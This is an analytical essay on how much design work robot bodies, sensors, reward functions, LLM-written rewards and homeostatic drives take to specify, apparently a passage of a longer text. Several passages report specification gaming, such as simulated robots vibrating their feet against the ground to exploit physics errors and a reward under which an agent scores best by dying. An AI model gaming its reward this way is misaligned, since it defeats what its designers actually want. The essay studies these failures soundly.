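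The objection applies equally to the reduction claim when its supporters say that the body saves computation. We can still compare the total specification of two complete designs if both pass the same test. The comparison doesn't require gradually turning one design into the other or knowing how much of the work each body did.

Another proposal is to design bodies using information theory, which Pitti and colleagues (2024) apply in *Informational Embodiment* to perception, control and the body itself. One of their principles is to maximize entropy, which means using the available signals as evenly as possible and avoiding redundancy. Hoffmann replies in *The body is not there to compute* that this makes sense for sensors but could make a body brittle. An animal that can reach for something in several ways can still reach it when one fails. Hoffmann would instead measure performance on the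 task and let a learning algorithm improve it. This seems more practical, but someone then has to write the measure of performance, which is the problem of reward design again.

### Choosing sensors

The arrangement of sensors can replace a calculation almost exactly. A fly moving forward can judge how far away an object is from how fast its image moves across the eye. If the fly moves at speed v, and the object is at distance D and at an angle φ from the direction of travel, the image moves at an angular speed of

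(v/D) sin φ

Because of the sine, an object to the side appears to move faster than one nearly straight ahead at the same distance. With evenly spaced light sensors, the fly's nervous system would have to correct for this. But Müller and Hoffmann describe how a housefly's sensors are closer together toward the front, with gaps that follow the same sine. If each gap is k sin φ, the image crosses it in

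k sin φ ÷ [(v/D) sin φ] = kD/v

Because the angle cancels out, the same simple circuit can work everywhere in the eye to measure distance. Franceschini and colleagues built a robot that uses this principle to avoid obstacles.

This case fits the conservation claim unusually well. A robot's designer has to put the sine into either the program or the spacing of the sensors, and the description is about equally long either way. The choice could still affect the labor, because an engineer can correct a program more easily than an eye. The calculation also assumes that the object stays still and the robot moves in a straight line, and the designer has to decide whether those assumptions are good enough.

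Designers must also choose how far the sensors reach. In Langer and Ay's racetrack experiments, the best feeler lengths covered a little under half of the tested range, so choosing one takes only a little more than 1 selection bit. The choice is easy only because the researchers had already decided that the agents would have two feelers and what the feelers would detect.

On real robots, placing a sensor can mean redesigning the part that holds it. Ranger senses contact with the ground from the way its feet deform, so each foot also has to work as a sensor. The designers also had to decide when to trust the readings. They scheduled the main check on the robot's motion for the middle of a step, because the vibrations from the last footfall have died down by then and there is still time to adjust where the next foot lands.

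A suitable body can make some sensors unnecessary. In *Variable-Impedance Muscle Coordination under Slow-Rate Control Frequencies and Limited Observation Conditions*, Asai, Noda and Morimoto (2025) simulated a one-legged robot moving over uneven ground. Five times per second, a neural network set target angles for the hip, knee and ankle. The researchers removed the sensors for the joint angles and for all rotation speeds, and gave the network its own previous targets instead. Robots with fixed joint stiffness stayed up for 20 seconds in at most 16% of tests. Robots with adjustable, muscle-like legs, in which some muscles crossed two joints, did so in 95.8%. These legs followed the targets closely enough that the network could use its previous targets in place of measured positions.

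The muscles gave the network more to learn, since it had to output eight numbers at each step instead of three. When the network had all its sensors and could act 10 or 20 times per second, some of the fixed-stiffness robots learned faster than the one with muscles. The muscles' advantage also depends on having real muscles or springs. In the simulation, a formula calculated the force at each joint from the angles and speeds that the network didn't receive, so an engineer who imitated these muscles with ordinary motors would have to put the sensors back.

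### Letting a search design the body

A computer could do the work of choosing a body. Hoffmann and Müller trace this approach to evolutionary robotics, including Karl Sims's simulated creatures, whose bodies and controllers evolved together and found solutions that surprised people. In *Embodied intelligence via learning and evolution* (2021), Gupta and colleagues evolved bodies over generations, and each new body learned its own controller. Later generations tended to learn faster, which suggests that evolution can find bodies that need less training. The researchers still chose the body parts, the terrain and the tasks.

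More recent work with soft robots shows how much of the body's design an automated search can do. In *The Morphology-Control Trade-Off*, as in Zhang's study, the robots consist of blocks on a five-by-five grid. If each cell can be empty or hold one of four kinds of block, there are 5²⁵, or about 3 × 10¹⁷, possible grids. Specifying one takes about 58 bits, and an automated search means no person has to choose any of them. *The Morphology-Control Trade-Off* obtained 81 robots from a search that collects varied designs. A learning algorithm then trained a controller for each one on three tasks, and both the search and the training ran on a laptop.

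The study is weaker evidence about the trade-off itself. The researchers fitted the equation

score = β₀ + β₁ × (body complexity) + β₂ × (control complexity)

to the results for each task. Both β₁ and β₂ were positive in all three tasks, so robots with more complex bodies or controllers tended to score higher. In an equation of this form, that automatically implies a trade-off, because an increase in one kind of complexity can make up for a decrease in the other. But the equation explained only about 19% of the variation in scores for walking, 3% for walking with changes of direction and 19% for crossing obstacles.

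Their measure of control complexity also depends on the body. It counts the arithmetic operations a controller needs for each decision. All the controllers had the same two hidden layers of 256 units, so the differences presumably come from the numbers of inputs and outputs, which depend on how many parts the body has. A body with more actuators would then count as having a more complex controller even if it were no harder to control.

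Automated searches can also overlook promising bodies. Rückert and Neumann's result suggests one reason, which is that a good body may look mediocre until it has a good controller. A search that gives each body too little training could therefore discard it.

In *The Morphology-Control Trade-Off*, as in Zhang's study, people still supplied the building blocks, the training setup and the score. They also chose four measures of body complexity, which determined what counted as a varied set of robots, and took the simulator from earlier work. Some of these took this project very little effort because other people had already done the work. The human work also doesn't grow with the number of bodies, so a person who has set up the search for 81 robots could run it for 8,000 with little extra effort. If the search works, this saves a lot of human labor, though it requires more computing.

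Moving from the simulator to a real robot brings back some of the work. Hoffmann and Müller observe that the simulated bodies become models, which have to match real ones closely enough to be useful. The alternative is to evolve robots in hardware. Brodbeck and colleagues did this with small machines made of cubes, using automated manufacturing and testing, but the method is generally slow and expensive.

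The score is the hardest choice to leave to a search, because the search uses it to distinguish good designs from bad ones. The three tasks in the soft-robot study rewarded distance traveled, in one case toward a moving goal. This score is enough for comparing simulated blocks, but it doesn't penalize a robot for falling over as long as it keeps moving forward.

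## Reward terms and hidden choices in learned walking

Distance traveled may be a good enough score for simulated blocks, but robots rewarded only for speed rarely learn a walk that works outside the simulator. *Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions* (Escontrela, Peng and colleagues, 2022) describes how such robots flail their limbs or slam their feet into the ground, exploiting errors in the simulated physics to move forward. Engineers usually add terms to the reward, each to discourage one kind of bad movement.

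Some engineers now get good walking from reward functions with far fewer terms. They also choose postures, limits, random disturbances and recorded motions, any of which could specify what the missing terms would have, so the total work of specification may not have fallen.

### From the simulator to the robot

The simulator runs thousands of copies of the robot at once. Typically about 50 times per second, the policy, a fairly small neural network, receives a copy's joint angles and speeds, the direction of gravity, the commanded walking speed and the policy's own last output. It then outputs a target angle for every joint. A simple controller at each joint turns the target into a torque:

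torque = K_p × (target angle − actual angle) − K_d × (joint speed)

The joint behaves like a damped spring that pulls toward the target. The simulator computes how the body moves, and reinforcement learning adjusts the network.

The engineer then copies the finished network onto a real robot. No simulator gets the friction, masses and delays exactly right, so during training engineers give each simulated copy of the robot slightly different values, a method called domain randomization. A policy that works across the whole range will probably work on the real robot. *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots*, a 2026 review, credits this method and careful measurement of the robot with letting policies transfer without extra training in the real world. If the robot still misbehaves, the engineer corrects the simulator and trains the policy again.

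### A reward with 22 terms

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SSR*, trained a humanoid with a depth camera to climb stairs, step onto platforms 45 centimeters high and cross gaps 90 centimeters wide. Their reward has 22 terms, including these:

| Term | What it scores | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Speed tracking | How closely the robot matches the commanded speed | 1.0 |
| Joint deviation | Average distance of the joints from a default pose | −1.8 |
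| Action rate | Change in the joint targets from one step to the next | −0.12 |
| Impact velocity | How fast a foot is moving vertically during contact | −1.3 |
| Air time | Time a foot spends in the air beyond 0.4 seconds | −2.0 |
| Stumble | Sideways force on a foot of more than three times the vertical force | −2.0 |
| Foot spacing | Whether the feet stay at least 22 centimeters apart | 0.08 |

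Only two of the 22 terms score how well the robot follows its commands. Most of the others discourage ways of following them that would look odd, damage the motors or work only in simulation.

The reward has 22 weights, three more weights for groups of terms, six scales that determine how quickly a score falls, and at least six targets and thresholds. At 8 bits each, these 37 numbers take about 300 bits, not counting the formulas.

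Some reward terms also need exceptions. One estimates where a swinging foot will land and how much of the sole would have no ground under it. The estimate counts the ordinary tilt of a slope as missing ground, so the researchers switched the term off on slopes.

Besides this long reward, Yu and colleagues specified five kinds of terrain with 20 levels of difficulty each, rules for ending an attempt, 15 randomized quantities and 71 clips of human motion. But their robot has to do much more than walk, so a simpler task might need fewer reward terms.

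### Fewer than ten terms and 15 minutes

Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, added a term only if the robot needed it. They say that rewards for humanoids often have 20 or more terms. Theirs has fewer than 10:

- rewards for matching the commanded speed and turning rate
- a reward for lifting the swinging foot to a suitable height
- a penalty for moving far from a default pose
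- penalties for feet that cross or aren't parallel
- a reward for every step without a fall
- penalties for tilting the torso
- a penalty for abrupt changes in the joint targets

Two humanoids, the Unitree G1 and the Booster T1, learned with nearly the same reward terms to walk on rough ground despite random pushes. Training took 15 minutes on one RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card, and the researchers then ran the trained policies on the real robots.

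The speed comes mainly from the learning algorithms, which reuse old experience instead of discarding it after each update. Faster training also leaves time to test more versions of the reward. One card could try 32 in an eight-hour day, compared with one if each run took all day. Searching for a good reward would therefore take less time even if the reward were as hard to specify as before.

Seo and colleagues specified many things besides the reward. Comparing their recipe with rewards that have more terms suggests which of these things do the job of a reward term.

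| Choice | Reward term it could replace | Needed with a long reward too? |
|---|---|---|
| Default pose | None, and one term uses it | Usually |
| Limits on joint targets, calculated from the joints' range | Penalty for reaching a joint's limit | No |
| Ending the attempt if anything but a foot touches the ground | Penalties for collisions and falls | Usually, in some form |
| Adding mirror images of the robot's experience to the training data | Reward for a symmetrical gait | No |
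| Commanding zero speed 20% of the time | Penalty for moving when told to stand | Probably, in some form |
| Increasing the penalties as the robot learns to stay up | None | Often useful |
| Random friction, mass, joint gains and delays | None | Yes, to work on a real robot |
| Pushes and rough ground | Possibly rewards for lifting the feet and for recovering balance | Yes, for walking outdoors |
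| Settings of the learning algorithm | None | Yes |

Using mirror images clearly moves specification out of the reward, and probably reduces it. For each recorded step, the training program adds a copy with the left and right legs swapped. Someone has to specify how each joint's values change in the mirror image. In Yu and colleagues' version, three of a leg's six joints keep their sign and three reverse it, which takes 6 bits to specify. The signs follow from the robot's geometry, so they need no tuning. Khandelwal and Gupta's agent instead copied a reward term for symmetry between the joints, which has a weight that must be set.

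The limits on joint targets also take little work to specify. Seo and colleagues set each joint's limit to the distance from its default pose to the end of its range, so the numbers come from the robot's data sheet. They found that training also succeeded without these limits once the rest of the recipe was working.

The learning settings probably took much more work. An earlier version of one of the algorithms was unstable on these robots, so the researchers changed how it combines two estimates of future reward, how much it explores, how strongly it keeps the network's weights small, and several other settings. A discount factor of 0.97 worked better for walking, and 0.99 for imitating human motion. These settings make training fast and stable, but they aren't the reason the reward can be short, because the same reward also works with PPO, the standard algorithm in the field, though more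 slowly.

About a dozen of Yu and colleagues' terms have no obvious replacement in the recipe, including the penalties for torque, joint speed, foot slip and hard landings. The remaining terms may already discourage these behaviors, since a robot that changes its joint targets smoothly and stays near a comfortable pose has less opportunity for them. Or engineers may have been adding terms they didn't need, as most participants in Booth and colleagues' study did. In either case, total specification fell relative to common practice.

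This is weak evidence for the reduction claim, however, because the researchers didn't change the body. They shortened the reward for existing humanoids, which shows that some terms in long rewards are unnecessary, but not that a better body would make more of them unnecessary. They also didn't train the same robots with a longer reward for comparison. Their learning curves measure only how well the robots match the commanded speed, so a longer reward might still produce a gentler or more natural walk.

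### Letting energy choose the gait

An earlier experiment gives the body a larger role. Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots*, trained Unitree's four-legged A1 with the reward

−20|v − v\*| − (sideways speed)² − (turning rate)² − 0.04 × (motor power) + 20v\*

where v is the forward speed and v\* is the target speed. It doesn't mention gaits, footfalls or leg movements.

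The last term, a bonus for staying up, is easy to overlook. Without it, the robot would lose reward on nearly every step, and the best policy might be to fall over and end the attempt. A robot that stands still loses 20v\* for being too slow and gets 20v\* back from the bonus, for a total of zero. A robot walking at the target speed earns 20v\* minus the energy penalty. In training, the robot first learned to stand still and only later to move.

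Fu and colleagues trained a separate policy for each of three speeds, and each policy developed a different gait. At 0.375 meters per second the robot walked, putting down one foot at a time. At 0.9 it trotted, moving diagonal pairs of legs together, and at 1.5 it bounced with all four feet leaving the ground. The same gaits appeared on the real robot. Without the energy term, the simulated robots tapped their feet rapidly, which could burn out real motors.

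The gait depends on the body's size because gravity sets how fast a leg swings. Biologists compare animals of different sizes using the Froude number, v²/gh, where v is speed, g is the acceleration of gravity and h is hip height. The robot's values for its three gaits were 0.059, 0.316 and 1.110. Sheep change gait at similar values, published as 0.05, 0.30 and 1.10.

One energy term also replaced several penalties. Torque, changes in torque, foot slip, joint speed and the size of the actions all fell during training, although the reward included none of them. This is what we would expect if the reduction claim is right. The designer specifies a speed and a penalty on energy use, and the physics of the legs determines the footfalls.

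The short reward still needed a good deal of help:

- All 10 training attempts on perfectly flat ground produced unstable gaits, so even the "flat" terrain needed small irregularities. These also made rewards for lifting the feet unnecessary.
- The policy could move each joint's target by at most 0.15 or 0.4 radians from its standing position, which rules out many strange gaits.
- An attempt ended if the body dropped below 28 centimeters, rolled more than 0.4 radians or pitched more than 0.2.
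- A second network estimated friction, load and other conditions from recent movements so that the policy could adapt on the real robot.

Training a single policy for all speeds was harder. When the researchers varied the target speed during training, the robot learned to walk and trot but never to bounce. They had to train the three policies first, then have a fourth network imitate them before it practiced the speeds in between. Although minimizing energy could determine the gait at each speed, the learning algorithm needed this staged training to find all three gaits in a single policy.

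Even so, most of these choices are general. Neither a minimum body height nor bumpy ground specifies a trot. Not having to specify the gait does seem to reduce the designer's work, provided that the designer accepts whatever gait uses the least energy. A designer who wanted the robot to trot at 0.375 meters per second would have to add that to the reward.

### Replacing style terms with recorded motion

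Escontrela and colleagues used the same model of robot, but got the style of movement from 4.5 seconds of recordings of a German Shepherd. Their reward has two hand-written terms, for speed and turning rate, and one learned term for style. A second neural network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the dog's movements from the robot's. It outputs a number D close to 1 for movements that look like the dog's and close to −1 for those that don't. The style reward is

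max[0, 1 − 0.25(D − 1)²]

which is 1 when D is 1 and 0 when D is −1. As the robot improves, the discriminator has to learn subtler differences.

They compared this with two other rewards, one with the same two tracking terms plus 13 hand-written style terms, and one with no style terms. Cost of transport is the power a robot uses divided by the product of its weight and speed.

| Style reward | Actual speed when commanded to go 0.8 m/s | Cost of transport at four speeds |
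|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 m/s | 5.18 to 14.03 |
| 13 hand-written terms | 0.88 m/s | 1.37 to 1.54 |
| Learned from the dog | 0.77 m/s | 0.93 to 1.12 |

The robot with no style reward was rewarded for matching the commanded speeds, and it matched them well by vibrating its feet violently against the ground. This motion exploited inaccuracies in the simulator, and the researchers considered it too dangerous to try on the real robot. The dog recordings prevented this specification gaming at least as well as the 13 reward terms did.

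The recordings take many more bits to describe than the reward terms they replaced. At an assumed 30 frames per second and 8 bits per joint, 4.5 seconds of movement in 12 joints takes about 13,000 bits before compression, compared with 104 bits for 13 weights and perhaps a few thousand for their formulas. But the researchers didn't have to choose those bits one by one. They adapted other people's recordings to the robot's proportions with an existing method. If many other recordings of dogs would have worked as well, choosing this one took few selection bits.

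Escontrela and colleagues suggest that the robot is efficient partly because evolution made dogs efficient. Description length therefore probably rose while human labor fell, and much of the specification came from the dog. This method is harder to use for movements that no animal makes.

The dog data also led to a different gait. At 0.8 meters per second, Escontrela and colleagues' robot paced, moving the legs on each side together, while Fu and colleagues' robot trotted at 0.9 meters per second. The robots were the same model, so the gait depends on both the body and something else that favors one gait over another, such as an energy term or a recording.

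Humanoids can imitate people more directly. In *BeyondMimic*, Liao, Truong and colleagues (2025) rewarded a Unitree G1 for matching the positions, orientations, speeds and rotation rates of body parts in a recording. They added only three penalties, for reaching joint limits, jerky commands and collisions between body parts. With one set of reward weights and learning settings, the robot learned to sprint, dance and do two cartwheels in a row. In simulation, it could complete all 25 recordings, each several minutes long, and they tested 29 difficult excerpts on the real robot.

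The desired motion is now in the recording, so a new motion requires a new recording but no new reward. Unitree had already adapted the recordings to the robot's body, but Liao and colleagues still had to decide which body parts to track, when to stop a failed attempt and which parts of a recording to practice. In one test, the robot failed to learn any of the three long recordings after 30,000 rounds of training when it practiced all parts equally, but 8,000 to 10,000 rounds were enough when it practiced the difficult parts more often.

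The robot's physical properties also shortened the specification. Instead of tuning the stiffness and damping of every joint, the researchers calculated them from the inertia of its motor:

stiffness = inertia × ω², damping = 2 × inertia × ζ × ω

The controller's designers chose only two numbers for the whole robot, a natural frequency of 10 hertz (which determines ω) and a damping ratio ζ of 2. They used each joint's stiffness and maximum torque to calculate how far a command could move that joint, assuming the manufacturer had put stronger motors in joints that carry heavier loads. Relying on the manufacturer's decisions reduces the work for the controller's designers, but the total also includes the manufacturer's work.

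The researchers disagree about how much randomization such robots need, a difference that counting reward terms would not reveal. Liao and colleagues varied only friction, joint calibration and the torso's center of mass, and added random pushes, because too much randomization can make movements worse. Seo and colleagues used nearly the same reward but also varied body mass and joint gains, and found that this made the real robot steadier.

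Ghansah, An and colleagues (2026) point out in *FORGE* that large collections of recorded human motion are scarce and expensive, and that adapting them to a robot often produces movements it can't perform. They instead generate reference motions with a simplified simulation in which the robot is a single rigid block with massless limbs. With these references, a G1 learned to move at up to 2.8 meters per second and to hop on one leg. But the designers had to supply the gait's basic timing, which a recording would have provided. They built in a clock that sets when each foot should be on the ground, with the two feet half a cycle apart, and added rules for how the heel and toe make contact.

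Recordings don't always make the hand-written terms unnecessary, either. Yu and colleagues used nearly nine minutes of human motion to train a style reward, and still kept 20 hand-written terms for locomotion. They may not have needed all 20, but recordings of people can't fully specify how a robot with different feet should handle stairs and gaps.

### Rewards written by language models

Another way to save labor is to have a language model write and revise the reward. In *Eureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 a description of the task and the part of the simulator's code that defines what the reward can measure. GPT-4 wrote 16 reward functions in each round, then based the next round on the best one and a summary of how training with it went. With five rounds in each of five separate runs, it wrote 400 reward functions per task. The resulting rewards did better than those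 written by human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks.

People still had to supply a fitness function, which measures how well a finished policy does the task. It can be much simpler than a reward because it doesn't have to guide the robot toward success. For 20 of the tasks, it was 1 for success and 0 for failure. But the search selected rewards by their fitness scores, and the researchers used the same function to compare them with the human rewards, so the comparison can't reveal behavior that scores well but isn't what people wanted. People had also tuned the learning settings for the human-written rewards, which probably put GPT-4's rewards at a disadvantage.

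The specification therefore moved into the fitness function, the simulator's code and the language model's training data, which includes a lot of code that people wrote. This saves a lot of labor for someone with a new task and a good fitness function. *DrEureka*, a follow-up from 2024, extends this saving to domain randomization by having a language model design those settings as well as the reward. One of its tasks was balancing a four-legged robot on a yoga ball, for which no earlier settings existed.

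A simple measure of success can miss a bad gait. *ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that is told to trot but pulls itself along with its front legs and drags the hind ones. It moves forward and earns a high reward, and the training statistics may look fine. In their system, a second AI model watches videos of each trained policy and describes what is wrong. The system also records every reward it has tried, so it can return to an earlier one if later changes make things worse.

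They compared the system with five others on seven tasks. One task was to canter, a three-beat gait that is harder to describe than a trot. After an adjustment for falls, 70.5% of the system's stride cycles matched the target pattern, compared with 0.8% for Eureka. But two other systems without video feedback scored 67.8% and 70.8%, so video feedback wasn't necessary to produce a canter.

Removing parts of the system gives better evidence. Average accuracy on three gaits fell from 51% to 11% when the system couldn't use its record of earlier attempts, and to 2% when it couldn't use videos either. The researchers evaluated one selected policy from each search and didn't repeat the searches, so some of the drop may be luck. The drop is still large enough to suggest that a short description and a set of training statistics leave much of a gait unspecified. The videos supply information that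 an engineer would otherwise have to provide by watching the robot and editing the reward.

The judge then becomes part of the specification, and it can be wrong. Three AI models rated the finished gaits from 1 to 5 and gave one system's trot an average of 3.94, although that trot scored 0.0% on a measure that combines staying upright, matching the commanded speed, coordinating the feet and moving smoothly. People who compared videos of three other gaits preferred Sadikoglu and colleagues' system in 51% to 63% of cases, a fairly small advantage.

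Another approach divides the work between a language model and data. In *From LLM-Generated Specifications to Learned Quadruped Locomotion*, a 2026 paper, GPT-5.5 and Qwen 3.6 generate rules in a formal language for describing events over time. A rule might require a foot to land within a certain time of leaving the ground. The method then uses recordings of expert walking to set the thresholds and remove rules that the experts regularly break. Someone still has to provide the expert, even though nobody chooses the thresholds by hand. So far the researchers have tested the method only in simulation.

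### Why the number of terms is a poor measure

These methods both reduce specification and relocate it, and you can't tell reduction from relocation by counting reward terms. The count isn't well defined, because anyone can turn 20 terms into one by putting them inside a single formula. Fu and colleagues describe their reward as having three terms, but one of them contains separate penalties for the wrong speed, sideways movement and turning. Escontrela and colleagues' style reward is one term, but it contains a neural network with more than half a million learned parameters.

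Reward terms also differ in how precisely a designer has to choose them. None of these studies reports how often randomly chosen weights would have worked, so their term counts can't be converted into selection bits.

A choice outside the reward can also decide whether a robot succeeds. In *Architecture Is All You Need*, Werner, Yang and Ames (2025) trained policies for a G1 robot with the same reward but on different schedules. Some policies could use a map of the ground from the start. Others learned to balance without the map in the first half of training and got it in the second half. Both kinds earned almost the same reward during training, but on the real robot the second kind handled stairs and ledges where the first failed. Once someone has thought of the two schedules, specifying which one to use takes 1 bit.

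## Rewards derived from bodily needs, and the choice of setpoints

Every walking robot in these studies learned from a reward for something its designers wanted, such as speed or resemblance to a dog. Some researchers instead want to build agents whose reward comes from the needs of their own bodies, as it does in animals. If that worked, giving a robot a battery that runs down would already specify much of its reward, though someone would still have to decide how full the battery should be.

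### Reward as the reduction of a need

The standard construction combines reinforcement learning with the older idea that animals act to keep their internal state steady. Keramati and Gutkin introduced it in 2011 and gave a fuller account in 2014, in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*. They describe the body by a list of internal variables, H = (h₁, h₂, …), such as glucose level and temperature. Each variable has a setpoint, hᵢ\*. The drive is a single number for how far the body is from its setpoints:

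D(H) = (Σᵢ |hᵢ\* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

With n = m = 2, this is ordinary Euclidean distance. The homeostatic reward for a step is the amount by which the drive falls:

rₜ = D(Hₜ) − D(Hₜ₊₁)

A meal gives a hungry agent a positive reward, but gives a full agent a negative one because it pushes that agent past its setpoint.

Keramati and Gutkin prove that an agent that maximizes this reward also keeps its body as stable as it can. Let D₀, D₁, D₂ and so on be the drive at successive steps. With a discount factor of γ, the total reward is

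(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + … = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

Because the agent can't change D₀, the drive it starts with, the policy that maximizes reward is the one that minimizes the discounted sum of deviations.

This result depends on discounting. If γ is 1, the intermediate drives cancel out, and the total reward is the starting drive minus the final drive. Suppose one agent goes from a drive of 5 to 0 and stays there, while another goes from 5 to 20 and then to 0. Without discounting, both earn 5, although the second may have come close to dying. With γ at 0.9, the first still earns 5 and the second earns −15 + 0.9 × 20 = 3.

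Keramati and Gutkin conclude that animals must discount future rewards to stay healthy. That seems too strong, because the need for discounting comes from defining reward as the drop in drive from one step to the next. An agent penalized for its drive at every step would prefer the path that keeps drive lower, even without discounting. The homeostatic reward equals a potential-based shaping term minus (1 − γ) times the next step's drive, where γ is the discount factor. The shaping term helps the agent learn but can't change the best policy, so the small drive penalty defines the goal.

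A single setpoint can still produce behavior that nobody specified. In one experiment, animals got a cue before a daily injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days the drop in temperature gradually disappeared, and when the cue came without alcohol on the ninth day, the animals' temperature rose above normal. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agent also learned to warm itself when the cue appeared, before it was cold. Its only options were warming up and doing nothing, but nobody had to specify when it should choose each one.

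### Hungry or thirsty

Suppose an agent's energy is 3 below its setpoint and its water is 4 below. Its drive, measured as the Euclidean distance from the setpoints, is √(3² + 4²) = 5. Eating restores 3 units of energy and reduces the drive to 4, for a reward of 1. Drinking restores 4 units of water and reduces the drive to 3, for a reward of 2, so the agent prefers to drink.

Now suppose the designer counts energy deviations double, which could happen just by switching to an energy gauge with units half the size. The drive becomes √(6² + 4²), or about 7.2. Eating reduces it to 4, for a reward of about 3.2, while drinking reduces it to 6, for a reward of about 1.2. The agent now prefers to eat, although its body, the food and the water are the same as before.

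Any factor above 4/3 reverses the preference here, so the designer doesn't have to choose it precisely. If food and water are both nearby, the factor affects only which comes first. It matters much more when the agent can't have both, and the same factor then determines the outcome of every conflict between hunger and thirst.

The exponents also affect the reward. With Euclidean distance, a meal that earns 1 for a thirsty agent would earn 3 if the agent had enough water. If the drive is the squared distance (n = 2, m = 1), the meal earns 9 either way. Keramati and Gutkin choose n > m > 1 because the reward then has several properties that experimenters have found in animals. For example, hunger makes food more rewarding but reduces interest in sex. An engineer has no such data for deciding which other rewards should shrink when a robot's battery is low.

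### What the designer picks

A designer who uses this construction has to make at least the following choices:

- The variables: Keramati and Gutkin acknowledge that their theory covers only rewards with a regulated variable behind them, which leaves out social rewards and novelty.
- The level of detail: Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues (2021), in *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents*, point out that a variable could be the amount of food in the body or the concentration of glucose, and treat this choice as a parameter of the model.
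- A setpoint and a scale for each variable.
- The two exponents and the discount factor.
- The metabolism: in the original model the internal state stays fixed when the agent does nothing, so an agent that reached its setpoint once would never have to act again. Laurencon and colleagues added a body whose state changes by itself.
- What each food does to each variable, and how the agent can tell. Keramati and Gutkin assume that animals estimate this from taste and smell, which would explain why they like saccharin although it has no calories.
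- The limits beyond which the agent dies.

For an agent with two needs and two kinds of food, specifying the reward takes six numbers: two setpoints, one relative scale, two exponents and a discount factor. At 8 bits per number, that is 48 bits. Specifying the body takes ten more numbers, or 80 bits: two for the metabolism, four for the effects of the foods, and four for the upper and lower limits. In a simulator, a person has to write all 128 bits. On a real robot, the battery drains and the motors overheat at rates that nobody has to enter, so the designer may need to write only the 48 bits for the reward. That reduces the work, but those 48 bits include every decision about what the agent should seek.

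A setpoint can also replace a reward term exactly. Keramati and Gutkin model overeating by adding a bonus T to the reward for very tasty food. If the drive is the squared deviation of one variable, and each meal adds K to that variable, the bonus has the same effect as raising the setpoint by T/(2K). For example, if each meal adds 2 units, an agent with a bonus of 4 per meal eats just like one with no bonus and a setpoint 1 unit higher. In this case the conservation claim holds, since one number replaces the other.

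### Agents that learned to feed themselves

Naoto Yoshida and colleagues have done much of the work of applying the theory to learning agents. In *Homeostatic Agent for General Environment* (2018), Yoshida trained agents to maximize their chance of staying alive over many steps. The agents learned to eat food, avoid poison and keep their internal variables stable, in some environments from visual input.

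Yoshida, Daikoku and colleagues (2021), in *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis*, moved on to agents that control their movements continuously. They write that when the body is the source of reward, the reward's complexity is "outsourced" to the dynamics of the body and its environment. This is close to the conservation claim, although they present it as an advantage.

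They also compared several forms of homeostatic reward from earlier research, and the difference in drive worked best. One likely reason is how it scores death. Suppose that γ is 0.99, that the agent dies when its drive reaches 1, and that it can't do better than a steady drive of 0.5. If the reward is simply minus the drive, living forever gives a total discounted reward of −50, while starving within ten steps gives a total above −10, so the agent does best by dying quickly. For the same reason, Fu and colleagues' walking robot needed a bonus for staying upright. If the reward is the difference in drive, dying at a drive of 1 gives the same total as living at a drive of 1 forever, so the agent does better by living at 0.5.

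However, the difference form doesn't make survival valuable in itself. An agent already at its setpoint can earn at most zero total future reward, and it also gets zero if an accident kills it before its drive rises.

Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues (2024) ran the most detailed of these experiments, in *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*. They simulated a four-legged animal with eight motorized joints in a walled field that contained ten red and ten blue food balls. The animal has two internal variables, one for each color of nutrient, each with a setpoint of zero. Eating a ball adds 0.1 to the matching nutrient, and the body uses up that amount in about 33 seconds. The animal dies if either nutrient falls below −1 or, through overeating, rises above 1. The drive is the squared distance from the setpoints.

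The animals learned to walk, find food and choose the color of food they were short of, although no reward term mentioned food or walking. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, describe such movement as a side effect of controlling the internal state. But the researchers added small penalties to the 2024 reward for tilting the torso and using torque, to make training easier. Training could take up to 150 million steps, or about 87 days of simulated time.

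Learning to walk without a reward for walking isn't strong evidence for bodily needs, because a reward of 1 for each ball would also have given the animal a reason to walk. The drive also makes the animal stop eating when it has had enough and pick the nutrient it lacks. A designer could write those rules by hand, but they would depend on both nutrient levels and would probably resemble a drive.

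Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues then changed the metabolism and kept the reward formula the same. They tested each trained animal on food with a fixed mix of the two nutrients, so that it usually couldn't get the right amount of both. The results resembled three patterns that biologists have found in locusts:

| Metabolism | How the animals ate |
|---|---|
| The two nutrients run down separately | They came as close as they could to both targets |
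| A surplus of one nutrient makes up for a lack of the other | They ate too much of one by about as much as they ate too little of the other |
| The level of one nutrient never changes | They ate the right amount of the other and ignored this one |

The researchers could also produce the third pattern by changing the reward. They returned to the first metabolism and gave the blue nutrient 2, 4, 8 and then 16 times the weight of the red one in the drive. As the weight grew, the animals attended less and less to red. Yoshida and colleagues note that a nutrient that never leaves its setpoint is mathematically equivalent to one with no weight in the drive. A designer can therefore put this part of the specification in either the body or the reward. The equivalence is exact only in that extreme case, and some of the animals whose drives weighted the nutrients unequally died before the test ended.

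The tests also revealed a mistake that the setpoints couldn't prevent. During training, blue balls contained blue nutrient. In the tests, balls of both colors contained the same mix, which in some cases was mostly red. Animals that lacked blue nutrient apparently kept collecting blue balls anyway and took in far too much red. Their reward was correct throughout, but they had learned to go by color and couldn't see that the contents had changed.

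### Caring about someone else's needs

A drive based only on the agent's own body doesn't account for the needs of others. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, tested what makes an agent share food. One agent, the possessor, can either eat or pass food to a partner that cannot get food any other way. Each agent's energy is either high or low, and high energy becomes low with a probability of 0.1 per step. If either agent's energy stays low for ten steps in a row, the episode ends for both.

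Possessors that cared only about their own energy rarely shared, and their episodes stayed short. Letting them observe the partner's energy didn't help. They shared only when the researchers added the partner's drive to their own:

D = D_possessor + 0.5 × D_partner

The pairs then survived much longer. Possessors that could also observe the partner's energy were better at passing food when the partner needed it.

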